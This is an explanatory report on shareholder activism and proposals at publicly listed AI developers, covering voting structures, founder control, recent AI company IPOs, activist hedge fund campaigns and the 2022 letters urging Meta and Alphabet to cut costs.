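# Activist investors and shareholder proposals at listed AI developers

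## Who owns the listed AI developers and who can vote

Shareholder activism is the use of shareholders' rights to change a company's conduct. In its best-known form, an activist investor, usually a hedge fund, buys a stake in a company, demands changes such as lower costs, and profits if the share price rises. Shareholders can also put their own requests or rule changes to a vote at the annual meeting by filing a shareholder proposal. Pension funds, religious investors and advocacy groups use proposals to ask for oversight and disclosure. Both practices have reached AI developers because most of the largest now have public shareholders. How much either can achieve depends on who holds the shares and, even more, on who holds the votes.

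### Shares, boards and annual meetings

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder receives dividends if the board decides to pay any, and part of whatever is left if the company closes and pays its creditors. The holder can also sell the share, and at fast-growing technology companies most of an investor's return comes from a rise in the price. Most shares also carry a vote. Owning shares does not give the holder a right to manage the business, so someone who owns a million shares of Microsoft cannot tell its engineers to delay a model or cancel a data center.

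That authority belongs to the board of directors, whose members the shareholders elect. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. It sets executive pay and approves the largest commitments, such as acquisitions and the budget for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, which for AI developers means mainly data centers and chips). Directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, but US courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision. The board usually lets the executives handle daily matters, including most choices about training and releasing a model. An investor who wants a different choice therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them.

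At the annual meeting, shareholders elect directors, confirm the choice of auditor, and at intervals give an advisory vote on executive pay. They also vote on any shareholder proposals. Most of these are precatory, meaning they ask the board to act but do not bind it, even if a majority votes in favor. More than 175 shareholder proposals went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta over five years, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy advisor (a firm that recommends to institutional investors how to vote).

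Few shareholders attend the meeting. Most give someone else the authority to vote for them, which is called a proxy. Some weeks before the meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the items to be voted on and the board's recommendation on each, and a form for marking their votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies and securities markets, sets the rules for the proxy statement. Only people who held shares on a fixed earlier date, the record date, may vote.

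Investors often vote through an intermediary or have no vote. An individual who buys shares through a broker sends voting instructions to the broker. Without instructions, the broker may vote only on routine items such as the choice of auditor. Someone who invests through a fund usually has no vote, because the fund owns the shares and its manager decides how to vote them. A retirement saver may therefore bear the gains and losses of an AI developer while the fund manager's staff decide how to vote on its directors.

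### Kinds of owner and what each gains

An index fund holds shares in all or most of the companies on a published list, in proportion to their size. Its manager does not choose among them and cannot sell a company's shares over poor conduct. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, joined the stock market in June 2026. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that funds tracking MSCI indexes, with $5.79 trillion in assets, had to buy the shares within ten trading days. Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the company at less than half of what the offering price implied, but the funds still had to buy. Because index fund managers cannot sell in protest, they can influence a company only through votes and private talks.

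When a share price rises, the savers in an index fund receive almost all of the gain. The manager collects a small yearly fee on the assets, so its own income grows only slightly. Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people, and their managers traditionally take about a fifth of the profit on top of a yearly fee. If an index fund and a hedge fund each hold $1 billion of the same company and the price rises by 10%, each stake gains $100 million. An index manager that charges 0.03% a year earns an extra $30,000 in annual fees, while a hedge fund manager that takes 20% of the profit earns $20 million. This difference largely explains why hedge funds are more likely than index managers to start campaigns. A hedge fund can spend several million dollars on lawyers and public letters and still make money, while an index manager would pay the whole cost and receive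 very little of the gain.

Pension funds invest to pay retirement benefits over decades. A higher share price makes those benefits easier to finance and can reduce what employers, workers or taxpayers have to contribute, but the fund's staff do not normally receive a share of the gain. Because a large pension fund holds small stakes in a very wide range of companies, it also has a reason to care about damage that one company does to others. If an AI developer raised its profits through conduct that led to costly failures at banks or hospitals, the fund's losses on other holdings could cancel its gain on the developer. Religious investors and advocacy groups often hold far smaller stakes. Financial gain may not matter to them, and they hold shares chiefly to get proposals on the ballot.

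Retail holders are individuals who invest their own money. They keep all of any after-tax gain, but each has few votes, and they vote less regularly than institutions do. Their influence at AI developers could still grow. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserved for retail investors up to 20% of the shares in its initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the general public.

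Two further groups matter more at AI developers than at most companies. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, so they gain directly when the share price rises. Suppliers and business partners also invest. When Anthropic went public, it sold about $26 billion of additional shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Anthropic 2026). Those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Such partners can profit both from a rising share price and from selling chips or computing capacity to the company, so they have little reason to ask it to spend less.

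### Companies that their founders control

A share usually carries one vote. Some technology companies have dual-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than those sold to the public. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders' special shares carry ten votes each. Glass Lewis calculated that this gives the founders a majority of the votes at each company, although they own less than 20% of its economic value.

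| Company | Share structure | Founders' voting power at the 2026 annual meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ten-vote and one-vote shares | 60.8% |
| Alphabet | Ten-vote, one-vote and non-voting shares | 52.9% |
| Microsoft | One vote per share | No founder control |
| Amazon | One vote per share | No founder control |

Suppose a company's founders own a fraction *f* of its shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one. The founders then hold 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, which is a majority once *f* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Holding 60.8% of the votes requires only about 13.4% of the shares. Founders with these shares could therefore sell most of their original stake and still win every ordinary vote.

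A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for electing directors. US stock exchanges exempt such companies from some governance requirements, including the rule that most directors must be independent of the company. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of its votes by himself. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a majority only when they vote the same way. Anthropic also describes itself as a controlled company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its IPO, states that its co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a share with no claim on profits, while a trust elects most of the board.

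Founder control limits what outside shareholders (those who are neither founders nor other insiders) can do. If Zuckerberg votes against a proposal at Meta, it can win at most 39.2% of the vote, even if every other holder supports it. The corresponding limit at Alphabet is 47.1%. Founders can also block attempts to end their control. In 2026, most outside shareholders at both companies voted to abolish the voting structure and lost. At Microsoft and Amazon, a proposal can pass if the large fund managers support it, and it is at least arithmetically possible for a dissident candidate to win a board seat.

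Supporters of dual-class shares argue that they let a founder pursue projects that take many years to pay off, without fear of investors who want quick profits. Critics answer that the founder bears only a small part of the loss if a project fails, and that nobody can remove the founder. Both arguments apply to AI safety. Whether a founder's control protects safety work depends on the founder's judgment, because a founder with a secure voting majority can refuse both a hedge fund's demand to cut a safety team and a pension fund's request to explain what that team has found.

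### Which AI developers have public shareholders

By December 2026, investors could buy shares in most of the leading US developers and several Chinese ones. The table gives the date each company's shares first traded publicly. Alphabet and Meta were then called Google and Facebook.

| Company | Main AI models | Public trading began |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI | March 1986 |
| Amazon | Nova | May 1997 |
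| Alphabet | Gemini | August 2004 |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | May 2012 |
| Zhipu (Hong Kong) | GLM | January 2026 |
| MiniMax (Hong Kong) | MiniMax | January 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Grok | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | November 2026 |

The four older US companies earn most of their money from advertising, software, retail or cloud computing, so their shareholders own an AI developer together with a large, profitable business that helps pay for it. The same is largely true of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three big Chinese internet groups that develop AI models and also trade in Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax are closer to pure AI companies. The SEC's rules on shareholder proposals do not apply to any of these Chinese companies, so the US tools of shareholder pressure have no direct counterpart there.

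SpaceX also combines AI with other businesses. It had recently merged with xAI when it raised $75 billion in its IPO, so its new shareholders bought into rockets and satellites as well as the Grok models. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the offering as the first of three very large AI offerings expected that year. The second, Anthropic's, was larger. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion voting shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. Anthropic has no older business to offset weak results in AI, which makes it the first US company to give public investors a stake in a frontier AI developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and in little else. That stake is small so far. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs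 Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for the offering, at which the shares sold to the public came to about 6% of the company.

The third expected offering, OpenAI's, had not taken place by early December 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Such a filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees the company's accounts, and does not commit the company to selling shares. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, saying the company had much to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The target moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

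AI developers that are still private also face investors' expectations. Landymore summarizes press reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. Days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, the prospect of public shareholders can change a developer's priorities before those shareholders can vote.

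### Two directions of pressure

Financial investors, led by activist hedge funds, press AI developers for lower costs and higher returns. Pension funds, religious investors and advocacy groups press them to oversee AI risks and disclose more about those risks. The two demands do not always conflict. Glass Lewis observed that shareholders increasingly examine how boards govern spending on AI. A hedge fund worried about waste could support the same request for a report on data centers as a pension fund worried about emissions. A serious accident would also hurt the share price, so even investors who care only about money have some reason to want careful testing.

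Caution and shareholders' financial interests do conflict when caution costs money now and its benefit is uncertain or goes to people who own no shares. A developer that holds back a model for further tests gives up revenue, and its competitors may not wait. Anthropic is likely to face this choice under public scrutiny. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. The company was also likely to spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burned billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).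 If that patience runs out while other shareholders are asking for more caution, it is unclear which group would prevail, or whether either could influence a company whose founders hold most of the general vote.

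## How an activist fund runs a campaign at a technology company

An activist hedge fund usually owns less than 5% of a large technology company, and sometimes less than 1%, which is rarely enough to decide a vote. The fund therefore campaigns to persuade the other shareholders, or to convince the board that they would side with it. Diligent (2026), a firm that sells governance software and data, counted more than 1,000 target companies worldwide in 2025, for the third year in a row. Well over half of the activity was in the United States.

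### Choosing a target and buying the shares

A fund looks for a company whose shares would be worth more if it were run differently. Typical signs are a share price that lags behind competitors', low profit margins, or a series of expensive acquisitions. The fund also checks whether a founder controls the votes and how often directors stand for election. If only a third stand each year, winning control of the board takes at least two annual meetings.

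Activ
 funds now also target companies for using AI too slowly. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (2026) describes a letter in which the hedge fund Starboard Value told the travel company TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster. In the same month, Elliott Investment Management, one of the largest activist funds, pressed London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI strategy better, apparently because Elliott thought investors were too afraid of disruption. Not all activists object to heavy spending on AI. Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, called criticism of the investment plans at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet "misguided", according to Jewish News' *Bill Ackman urges investors to “applaud not boo” big tech’s AI spending*.

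Once it has a target, the fund buys shares quietly, because the price tends to jump when the market learns who is buying. Shares in Workday, a maker of human resources software, rose nearly 9% on the day Elliott disclosed a stake of more than $2 billion, even though Elliott backed the existing management (Reuters, *Workday rises after Elliott reveals $2 billion stake, endorses leadership*, 2025). A jump of that size adds about $180 million to a $2 billion stake, but it also makes further shares more expensive.

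US law limits how long a fund can build a stake in secret. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares and wants to influence the company must file a Schedule 13D with the SEC. The investor must disclose its identity, the size of its stake, the source of the money and any plans for the company, such as a merger or a change of directors. Since February 2024, the deadline has been five business days after crossing 5%. It was previously ten calendar days, during which a fund could keep buying from holders who did not know a campaign was coming. Investors who agree to act together count as one holder, so three funds with 2% each may have to file. Passive investors may use a shorter form, Schedule 13G.

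The rule that investors must file a Schedule 13D when they acquire more than five percent of a company's voting shares hardly matters at the largest AI developers. Five percent of a company worth $3 trillion costs $150 billion, more than any activist fund manages. A fund can therefore buy several billion dollars of shares without filing one. The stake then appears only in the quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers publish, up to 45 days after the quarter ends. Antitrust law can force earlier disclosure to the company, since a buyer who is not purely passive must notify the government and the target before acquiring voting shares above a set value. Funds often delay that step by using derivatives, contracts that follow the share price but carry no votes.

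### Private talks, public letters and settlements

Most campaigns begin with a private meeting, where the fund presents its analysis to the chief executive or the chair and says what it wants. Both sides have reasons to keep the talks quiet, because the board avoids embarrassment and the fund may get its changes without paying for a fight. If the talks stall, the fund can publish a letter, which costs little and doesn't commit it to anything. The letter is addressed to the board but meant for the other shareholders, whose calls and votes the directors have to take seriously.

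The board can refuse, make some of the changes on its own, or settle. A settlement, which companies usually call a cooperation agreement, gives the fund one or more board seats. In return the fund accepts a standstill, a fixed period in which it will not nominate rival candidates, campaign in public or buy shares beyond an agreed limit. It normally also promises to vote with the board. The company often repays part of the fund's costs.

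Activists usually get onto a board by settling with the company. Settlements accounted for 92% of the campaigns that won seats in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Activism Retrospective* (2026). The new director does not have to work for the fund. When Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose products include servers for AI data centers, settled with Elliott in July 2025, it appointed Robert Calderoni, the chairman of the chip equipment maker KLA. Calderoni also took charge of a new strategy committee, and the company agreed to share information with the fund. Reuters' *HPE adds KLA chair to board in pact with activist investor Elliott* (2025) put Elliott's stake at more than $1.5 billion. A year after the settlement, Elliott had raised its holding to about 2.4% of the shares, according to Diligent.

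On a board of eleven, a single director appointed by the fund can ask for figures, question the budget and speak to the chief executive in private, but can still lose every vote. The appointee also has the same legal duties as the other directors and may not put the fund's interests first.

### The proxy contest

If neither side gives way, the fund can nominate its own board candidates and ask shareholders to elect them. Company rules typically set a nomination window that closes about three months before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, so many settlements come just before that date. The fund then files its own proxy statement, sends it to shareholders, and tries to win over the large fund managers and the proxy advisors. In a contested election, the candidates with the most votes usually fill the available seats, even without a majority.

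Until 2022, the company and the fund each sent out their own voting card in a contested board election. A shareholder voting by proxy generally had to choose one card and could not freely combine candidates from both. For meetings after August 31, 2022, the SEC requires a universal proxy card, which lists all the candidates. The fund must also seek votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders can now replace one weak director and keep the rest, which makes a contest riskier for individual board members. The change can also hurt the fund, because voters who accept its criticism may still reject its least qualified candidate.

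### What a campaign costs and who gains

Suppose a fund buys $2 billion of shares in a company worth $3 trillion, or about 0.07% of it. If the campaign raises the share price by 10%, the fund gains $200 million, and shareholders as a whole gain $300 billion. More than 99.9% of the benefit goes to shareholders who took no part in the campaign. A pension fund that owns 1% of the company gains $3 billion without spending anything on the campaign.

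The fund alone pays for lawyers, advisors, advertising and the firms that contact shareholders. Nickolay Gantchev, a finance economist, estimated in 2013 that an average US campaign ending in a proxy contest cost the activist about $10.7 million. Contests at very large companies cost more. With a budget of $30 million, the result depends heavily on the size of the stake:

| Value of the stake | Gain if the price rises 10% | Gain after a $30 million contest |
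|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $4 million | –$26 million |
| $300 million | $30 million | 0 |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $170 million |

If a contest costs *C* and has probability *p* of raising the share price by a fraction *r*, the fund needs a stake worth at least *C* / (*pr*) to expect to break even. For a $30 million contest with a one-in-three chance of a 10% rise, that stake is $900 million. The calculation leaves out the risk that the shares fall for unrelated reasons while the fund holds them, and such a fall can easily cost the fund more than the contest does.

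Economists call the other shareholders free riders. They have good reason to let the fund pay for the campaign, and the fund cannot charge them. Funds therefore pass over many improvements that would benefit shareholders as a whole, and prefer demands that other investors will quickly recognize as valuable, such as a share buyback or a higher margin target. Demands that mainly benefit the public are even harder to finance this way. Better testing of an AI model, for example, might prevent a disaster without ever raising the share price.

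### Campaigns where no founder had control

In April 2013 the hedge fund ValueAct disclosed that it held about $2 billion of Microsoft, or 0.8% of the shares. It argued, mostly in private, that Microsoft should concentrate on business software and cloud services and spend more carefully on devices. In August the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced plans to retire. A week later, shortly before the deadline for nominating directors, Microsoft offered a board seat to ValueAct's president, Mason Morfit, who joined in 2014 and stayed until 2017. Ballmer's successor, Satya Nadella, built up the cloud business that now runs much of the company's AI work. ValueAct supported that strategy, but its contribution is hard to judge because Microsoft's directors were already pressing Ballmer for faster change.

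Elliott was more confrontational at Twitter. It held about 4% of the company, worth over $1 billion, when its plan became public in February 2020. It nominated four directors, and its main demand was to replace the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who was also running the payments company Square. The two sides settled within two weeks. Elliott's Jesse Cohn and an executive of the investment firm Silver Lake received board seats, Silver Lake invested $1 billion, and Twitter promised to buy back $2 billion of its shares. Dorsey kept his job, subject to a review by a board committee, and did not leave until November 2021.

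Five activist funds held shares in Salesforce, a maker of business software, in early 2023. Starboard had criticized the company's profit margins in October 2022, and ValueAct, Elliott, Inclusive Capital and Third Point also bought shares. Elliott's stake alone was worth several billion dollars. The funds wanted higher margins and fewer large acquisitions. In January, Salesforce announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce. According to Sherwood News' *Salesforce is a dealmaking machine*, major management changes accompanied the layoffs, including the departures of the co-chief executive and the head of Slack, its messaging business. Morfit joined this board too. In March the company raised its margin target, increased its buyback program to $20 billion and dissolved the board committee that handled acquisitions, and Elliott dropped its plan to nominate directors. The share price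 roughly doubled in 2023, but the campaign explains only part of that gain because technology shares in general also had a very good year.

In 2026, Elliott ran a campaign at Synopsys, a company more directly involved in the technology behind AI. Engineers use its software to lay out the billions of transistors on advanced chips, including those of Nvidia and AMD. In March, Reuters' *Activist Elliott takes multibillion-dollar stake in Synopsys, source says* (2026) reported that the fund saw room for higher sales and better margins at the company, then worth over $80 billion. After about two months of talks, Synopsys added Elliott's Jesse Cohn to its board, expanding it to 11 members, and to the committee that nominates directors, Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters. Elliott accepted standstill and voting commitments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Settles with Elliott, Names Firm’s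 Jesse Cohn to Board* (2026).

Hedgeweek's *Synopsys adds Elliott managing partner to board* reports that the shares had risen about 20% since news of the stake. On a holding of $2 billion, the minimum implied by "multibillion-dollar", that is a paper gain of $400 million before Elliott's director had attended a meeting. Part of the gain may reflect demand for AI chips. Synopsys (2026) described Cohn's appointment in terms of strategic focus and disciplined execution and announced no specific cuts.

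A fund can also use its votes to stop a deal. In July 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, agreed to buy the data center company Core Scientific for $9 billion in shares. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025) recounted that Two Seas Capital, Core Scientific's largest outside shareholder, publicly opposed the sale, as did the proxy advisors ISS and Glass Lewis. Shareholders voted the deal down in October. Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) reported that Core Scientific's shares then rose 6%. Two Seas needed only to persuade other shareholders that their shares were worth more than the offer, at a time when investors were eager to own data centers.

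The most prominent investor campaign of the period aimed to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. Huang, a co-founder, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports about personal relationships and during a board investigation. The next day Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital published a letter, co-signed by Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, calling for a slow search that left open Huang's return. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), the two firms had disclosed a combined $2.13 billion of Nvidia shares. That is roughly 0.04% of the company.

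Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, replied on November 17 that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Ackman then attacked the directors on X, saying they had "rushed to judgment" and breached their duty to make informed decisions (webindia123's *Bill Ackman says Nvidia board rushed Jensen Huang's exit without proper scrutiny* (2026)). Glover (2026), in *Bill Ackman is asking the wrong question about Nvidia*, defended the board's refusal, arguing that an interim chief executive has little authority if employees expect the old one back, and that a bad finding after a reinstatement could force a second sudden change.

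Huang might also have used proxy access, which lets certain long-term Nvidia shareholders place board candidates in the company's own proxy materials. His 3.58% stake may have been large enough to qualify, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026).

The campaign never came to a shareholder vote. On November 22 President Trump called for Huang's return, and the next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board's announcement mentioned talks with Huang and "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) quoted an interview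 in which Trump called the intervention "very important". Altimeter and Atreides got the outcome they had asked the board to consider, but the directors had rejected it six days earlier and reversed their decision only after Trump spoke. The letter may have helped, but the timing suggests that political pressure mattered more.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known contest with a public aim took place at the oil company ExxonMobil. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm in San Francisco, wrote to ExxonMobil's board in December 2020. It owned about $40 million of shares, or 0.02% of the company. Its largely financial argument was that ExxonMobil had earned poor returns for years, had spent heavily on projects that needed high oil prices, and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. None of ExxonMobil's independent directors had experience in the energy industry outside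 the company. Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates who did, including former heads of an oil refiner and of the wind turbine maker Vestas.

The California teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, supported Engine No. 1's campaign from the start. ExxonMobil fought it by adding three directors of its own choosing, announcing a business unit for carbon capture and other low-carbon technology, and arguing that Engine No. 1's candidates would endanger the dividend. Engine No. 1 expected to spend about $30 million, and ExxonMobil expected to spend at least $35 million more than it would for an ordinary meeting.

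The vote depended on three index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the shares. ISS recommended three of Engine No. 1's four candidates, and Glass Lewis recommended two. BlackRock voted for three, Vanguard for two, and State Street for some of them. The large public pension funds of California and New York State supported all four. ExxonMobil paused its shareholder meeting on May 26, 2021 for about an hour while it continued to seek votes. Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve board seats in the final count.

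The contest did not pay for itself through the shares. They rose by about 40% between the first letter and the vote, mostly because oil prices recovered, and even that rise was worth only about $16 million on a $40 million stake. But the victory earned Engine No. 1 a reputation, and within a month it launched an index fund for the public. The campaign's success also depended on ExxonMobil's weakness. The company had lost $22 billion in 2020, so even managers who cared nothing about the climate had reason to want new directors. Critics of an AI developer with fast-growing revenue could not make the same financial argument.

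ExxonMobil later did less on climate than campaigners had hoped. In January 2022 the company set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2023, with the new directors on the board, it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. By then, record profits after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had removed much of the financial case against oil.

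The coalition behind the vote also broke up. Republican politicians accused the large fund managers of using other people's savings for politics, and the managers supported fewer environmental demands. In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors over a climate proposal and continued the case after they withdrew it. Two years later, according to Westcott (2026) in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, its shareholders approved moving its legal home to Texas, where the law allows companies to restrict who may file proposals. Engine No. 1 also changed direction, joining the oil company Chevron in January 2025 in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for data centers.

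Some investors with social aims still threaten a cheaper kind of contest, the "zero slate," in which the investor sends out its own voting materials but nominates nobody. This can put a question to shareholders but can't change who sits on the board. Westcott describes how Trillium Asset Management threatened the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club with one. BJ's had planned to leave Trillium's proposal on greenhouse gases off the ballot, but it gave in.

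### How campaigns fail

Investors can't win a board contest against founders who hold a majority of the votes, so those who wrote to Meta and Alphabet in 2022 could only try to persuade. At other companies, a rising share price is the board's best defense. In 2024 the hedge fund Trian, which controlled about $3.5 billion of Disney shares, sought two seats on Disney's board under the universal proxy rules. ISS recommended one of its candidates, Trian's founder Nelson Peltz. But Disney's shares rose by about a third in the three months before the vote, which weakened the claim that the company needed outside help. BlackRock sided with Disney, and Peltz received only about 31% of the votes.

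An activist fund usually loses the vote if the large index managers oppose it and hold a fifth of the shares or more. With 20% of the votes against it, the fund needs five eighths of the rest to reach a majority, and many individual holders do not vote. A fund that loses can still make money. Trian sold its Disney shares soon after its defeat and reportedly made about $1 billion, because the share price had risen.

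An activist fund can also sell its shares instead of starting a campaign. After Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 16% in 2026, Peers asked in *Microsoft’s Stock Slide Raises Specter of Activist Investors* whether another activist might take on the company. By then, the British hedge fund TCI, one of the investors that had written to Alphabet in 2022, had sold almost all of its Microsoft stake.

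## The 2022 letters to Meta and Alphabet and what followed

In the autumn of 2022, two hedge funds published letters urging AI developers to cut staff. Altimeter Capital, Brad Gerstner's technology fund, wrote to Meta in October, and the British fund TCI wrote to Alphabet in November. Neither fund could outvote the founders of the company it wrote to. By March 2023 the two companies had announced a total of about 33,000 job cuts. Altimeter's letter may not have prompted Meta's first round of layoffs, because Meta's filings show that the round was already in the budget two days after the letter appeared.

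### Altimeter's letter to Meta

Meta's shares lost about 63% of their value between January and late October 2022, and that summer the company reported its first fall in quarterly revenue since going public. It was spending about $10 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for virtual worlds entered through headsets. In his letter of October 24, "Time to Get Fit", Gerstner complained of "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency", according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*.

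Deccan Herald put Altimeter's stake at 0.1%. The fund had held a little over 2 million shares at the end of June, worth roughly $250 million at the October price. It asked Meta to do three things:

- cut the cost of its workforce by at least 20%
- cut capital expenditure by at least $5 billion, from $30 billion a year to $25 billion
- spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse

Gerstner calculated that this would double Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, to $40 billion a year. The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* lists savings of $10 billion on staff, $5 billion on capital expenditure and $5 billion on the metaverse, on top of existing free cash flow of about $20 billion. The savings may overlap, since much of the metaverse budget paid for engineers.

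Gerstner called Meta's increased AI investment "clearly well timed" and expected it to improve the company's existing products and lead to new ones, but he called a $100 billion bet on the metaverse "super-sized and terrifying". His request to cut capital expenditure also applied to part of the AI investment he praised. Two days after his letter, Meta (2022) forecast capital expenditure of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed almost all of the growth to AI capacity.

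Altimeter ended the letter by saying it had no demands and only wanted to share its thoughts. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so the fund could not have enforced any demands.

### TCI's letters to Alphabet

TCI, which Christopher Hohn founded in 2003, wrote to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on November 15. Hohn's main complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg, was that "the company has too many employees and the cost per employee is too high." Alphabet's workforce had grown by about 20% a year since 2017. PYMNTS reported that in the latest quarter Alphabet's expenses had risen 18% from a year earlier, while its revenue had risen only 6%. Its operating profit fell by almost a fifth, from $21.0 billion to $17.1 billion.

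Hohn wanted Alphabet to employ fewer people and pay them less. He had concluded from conversations with former executives that far fewer people could run the business. He also asked Alphabet to publish a target for its profit margin, buy back more shares and reduce losses in Other Bets, the division that includes the self-driving car company Waymo.

TCI valued its stake at $6 billion. International Business Times cited a calculation that this was about 0.27% of the company, just outside the 20 largest holdings. But Alphabet was then worth about $1.3 trillion, so $6 billion of shares would have been closer to 0.5%. On either figure, TCI had far more money at risk than Altimeter but only slightly more voting power.

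On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6% of its workforce. Hohn wrote again the same day. He welcomed the decision but pointed out that Alphabet had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted a workforce of around 150,000, a reduction of about 20%, and lower pay for those who stayed, according to Business Insider. The reduction would have eliminated roughly 37,000 jobs, three times as many as Alphabet had announced, and left the company with slightly fewer employees than at the end of 2021.

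### What the companies did

| Date | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Slows or stops hiring for most mid-level and senior posts | |
| July 2022 | Zuckerberg says many teams will shrink | Pichai says hiring will slow |
| September 29 | Freezes hiring | |
| October 24 | Altimeter's letter | |
| Late October | Plans to keep 2023 headcount flat | Plans to cut hiring by more than half |
| November 9 | Announces 11,000 job cuts | |
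| November 15 | | TCI's first letter |
| January 20, 2023 | | Announces 12,000 job cuts; TCI's second letter |
| February 1 | Declares a "year of efficiency" and adds $40 billion to its buyback program | |
| March 14 | Announces 10,000 more job cuts and closes 5,000 open positions | |

Meta's first round of layoffs cut 13% of its staff. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (2022), Zuckerberg wrote that he had expected the pandemic's jump in online commerce to be permanent and had hired accordingly. He attributed the cuts to the weak revenue outlook and a wish to run the company more efficiently, and did not mention Altimeter.

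Zuckerberg gave a different justification for the second round of layoffs. In *Update on Meta's Year of Efficiency* (2023), he wrote that the company should prepare for years of higher interest rates, geopolitical instability and tighter regulation. He also wrote that many things had gone faster since the first round, and that he thought he had underestimated how much management, office space and support staff low-priority projects required.

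Meta lowered its forecast of total expenses for 2023 at every update through April:

| Date of forecast | Total expenses in 2023 | Capital expenditure in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2022 | $96–101 billion | $34–39 billion |
| November 9, 2022 | $94–100 billion | $34–37 billion |
| February 1, 2023 | $89–95 billion | $30–33 billion |
| March 14, 2023 | $86–92 billion | no new forecast |
| April 26, 2023 | $86–90 billion | $30–33 billion |
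| Actual | $88.15 billion | $28.1 billion |

The midpoint of Meta's forecast expense range fell by $10.5 billion in six months. In July Meta raised the range to $88–91 billion because of legal costs. Meta (2023) attributed the lower capital expenditure in the February forecast to a cheaper data center design that could support both AI and other work. Meta had already canceled several data center projects because of the change in design, at a cost of $1.3 billion.

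A comparison of Altimeter's requests with Meta's results shows a close match on staff and none on the metaverse.

| Altimeter's request | Meta in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Headcount fell 22% |
| Cut capital expenditure to $25 billion | Fell from $32.0 billion to $28.1 billion |
| Cap metaverse spending at $5 billion | Operating loss at Reality Labs, the metaverse division, rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion |
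| Raise free cash flow to $40 billion | Rose from $18.4 billion to $43.0 billion |

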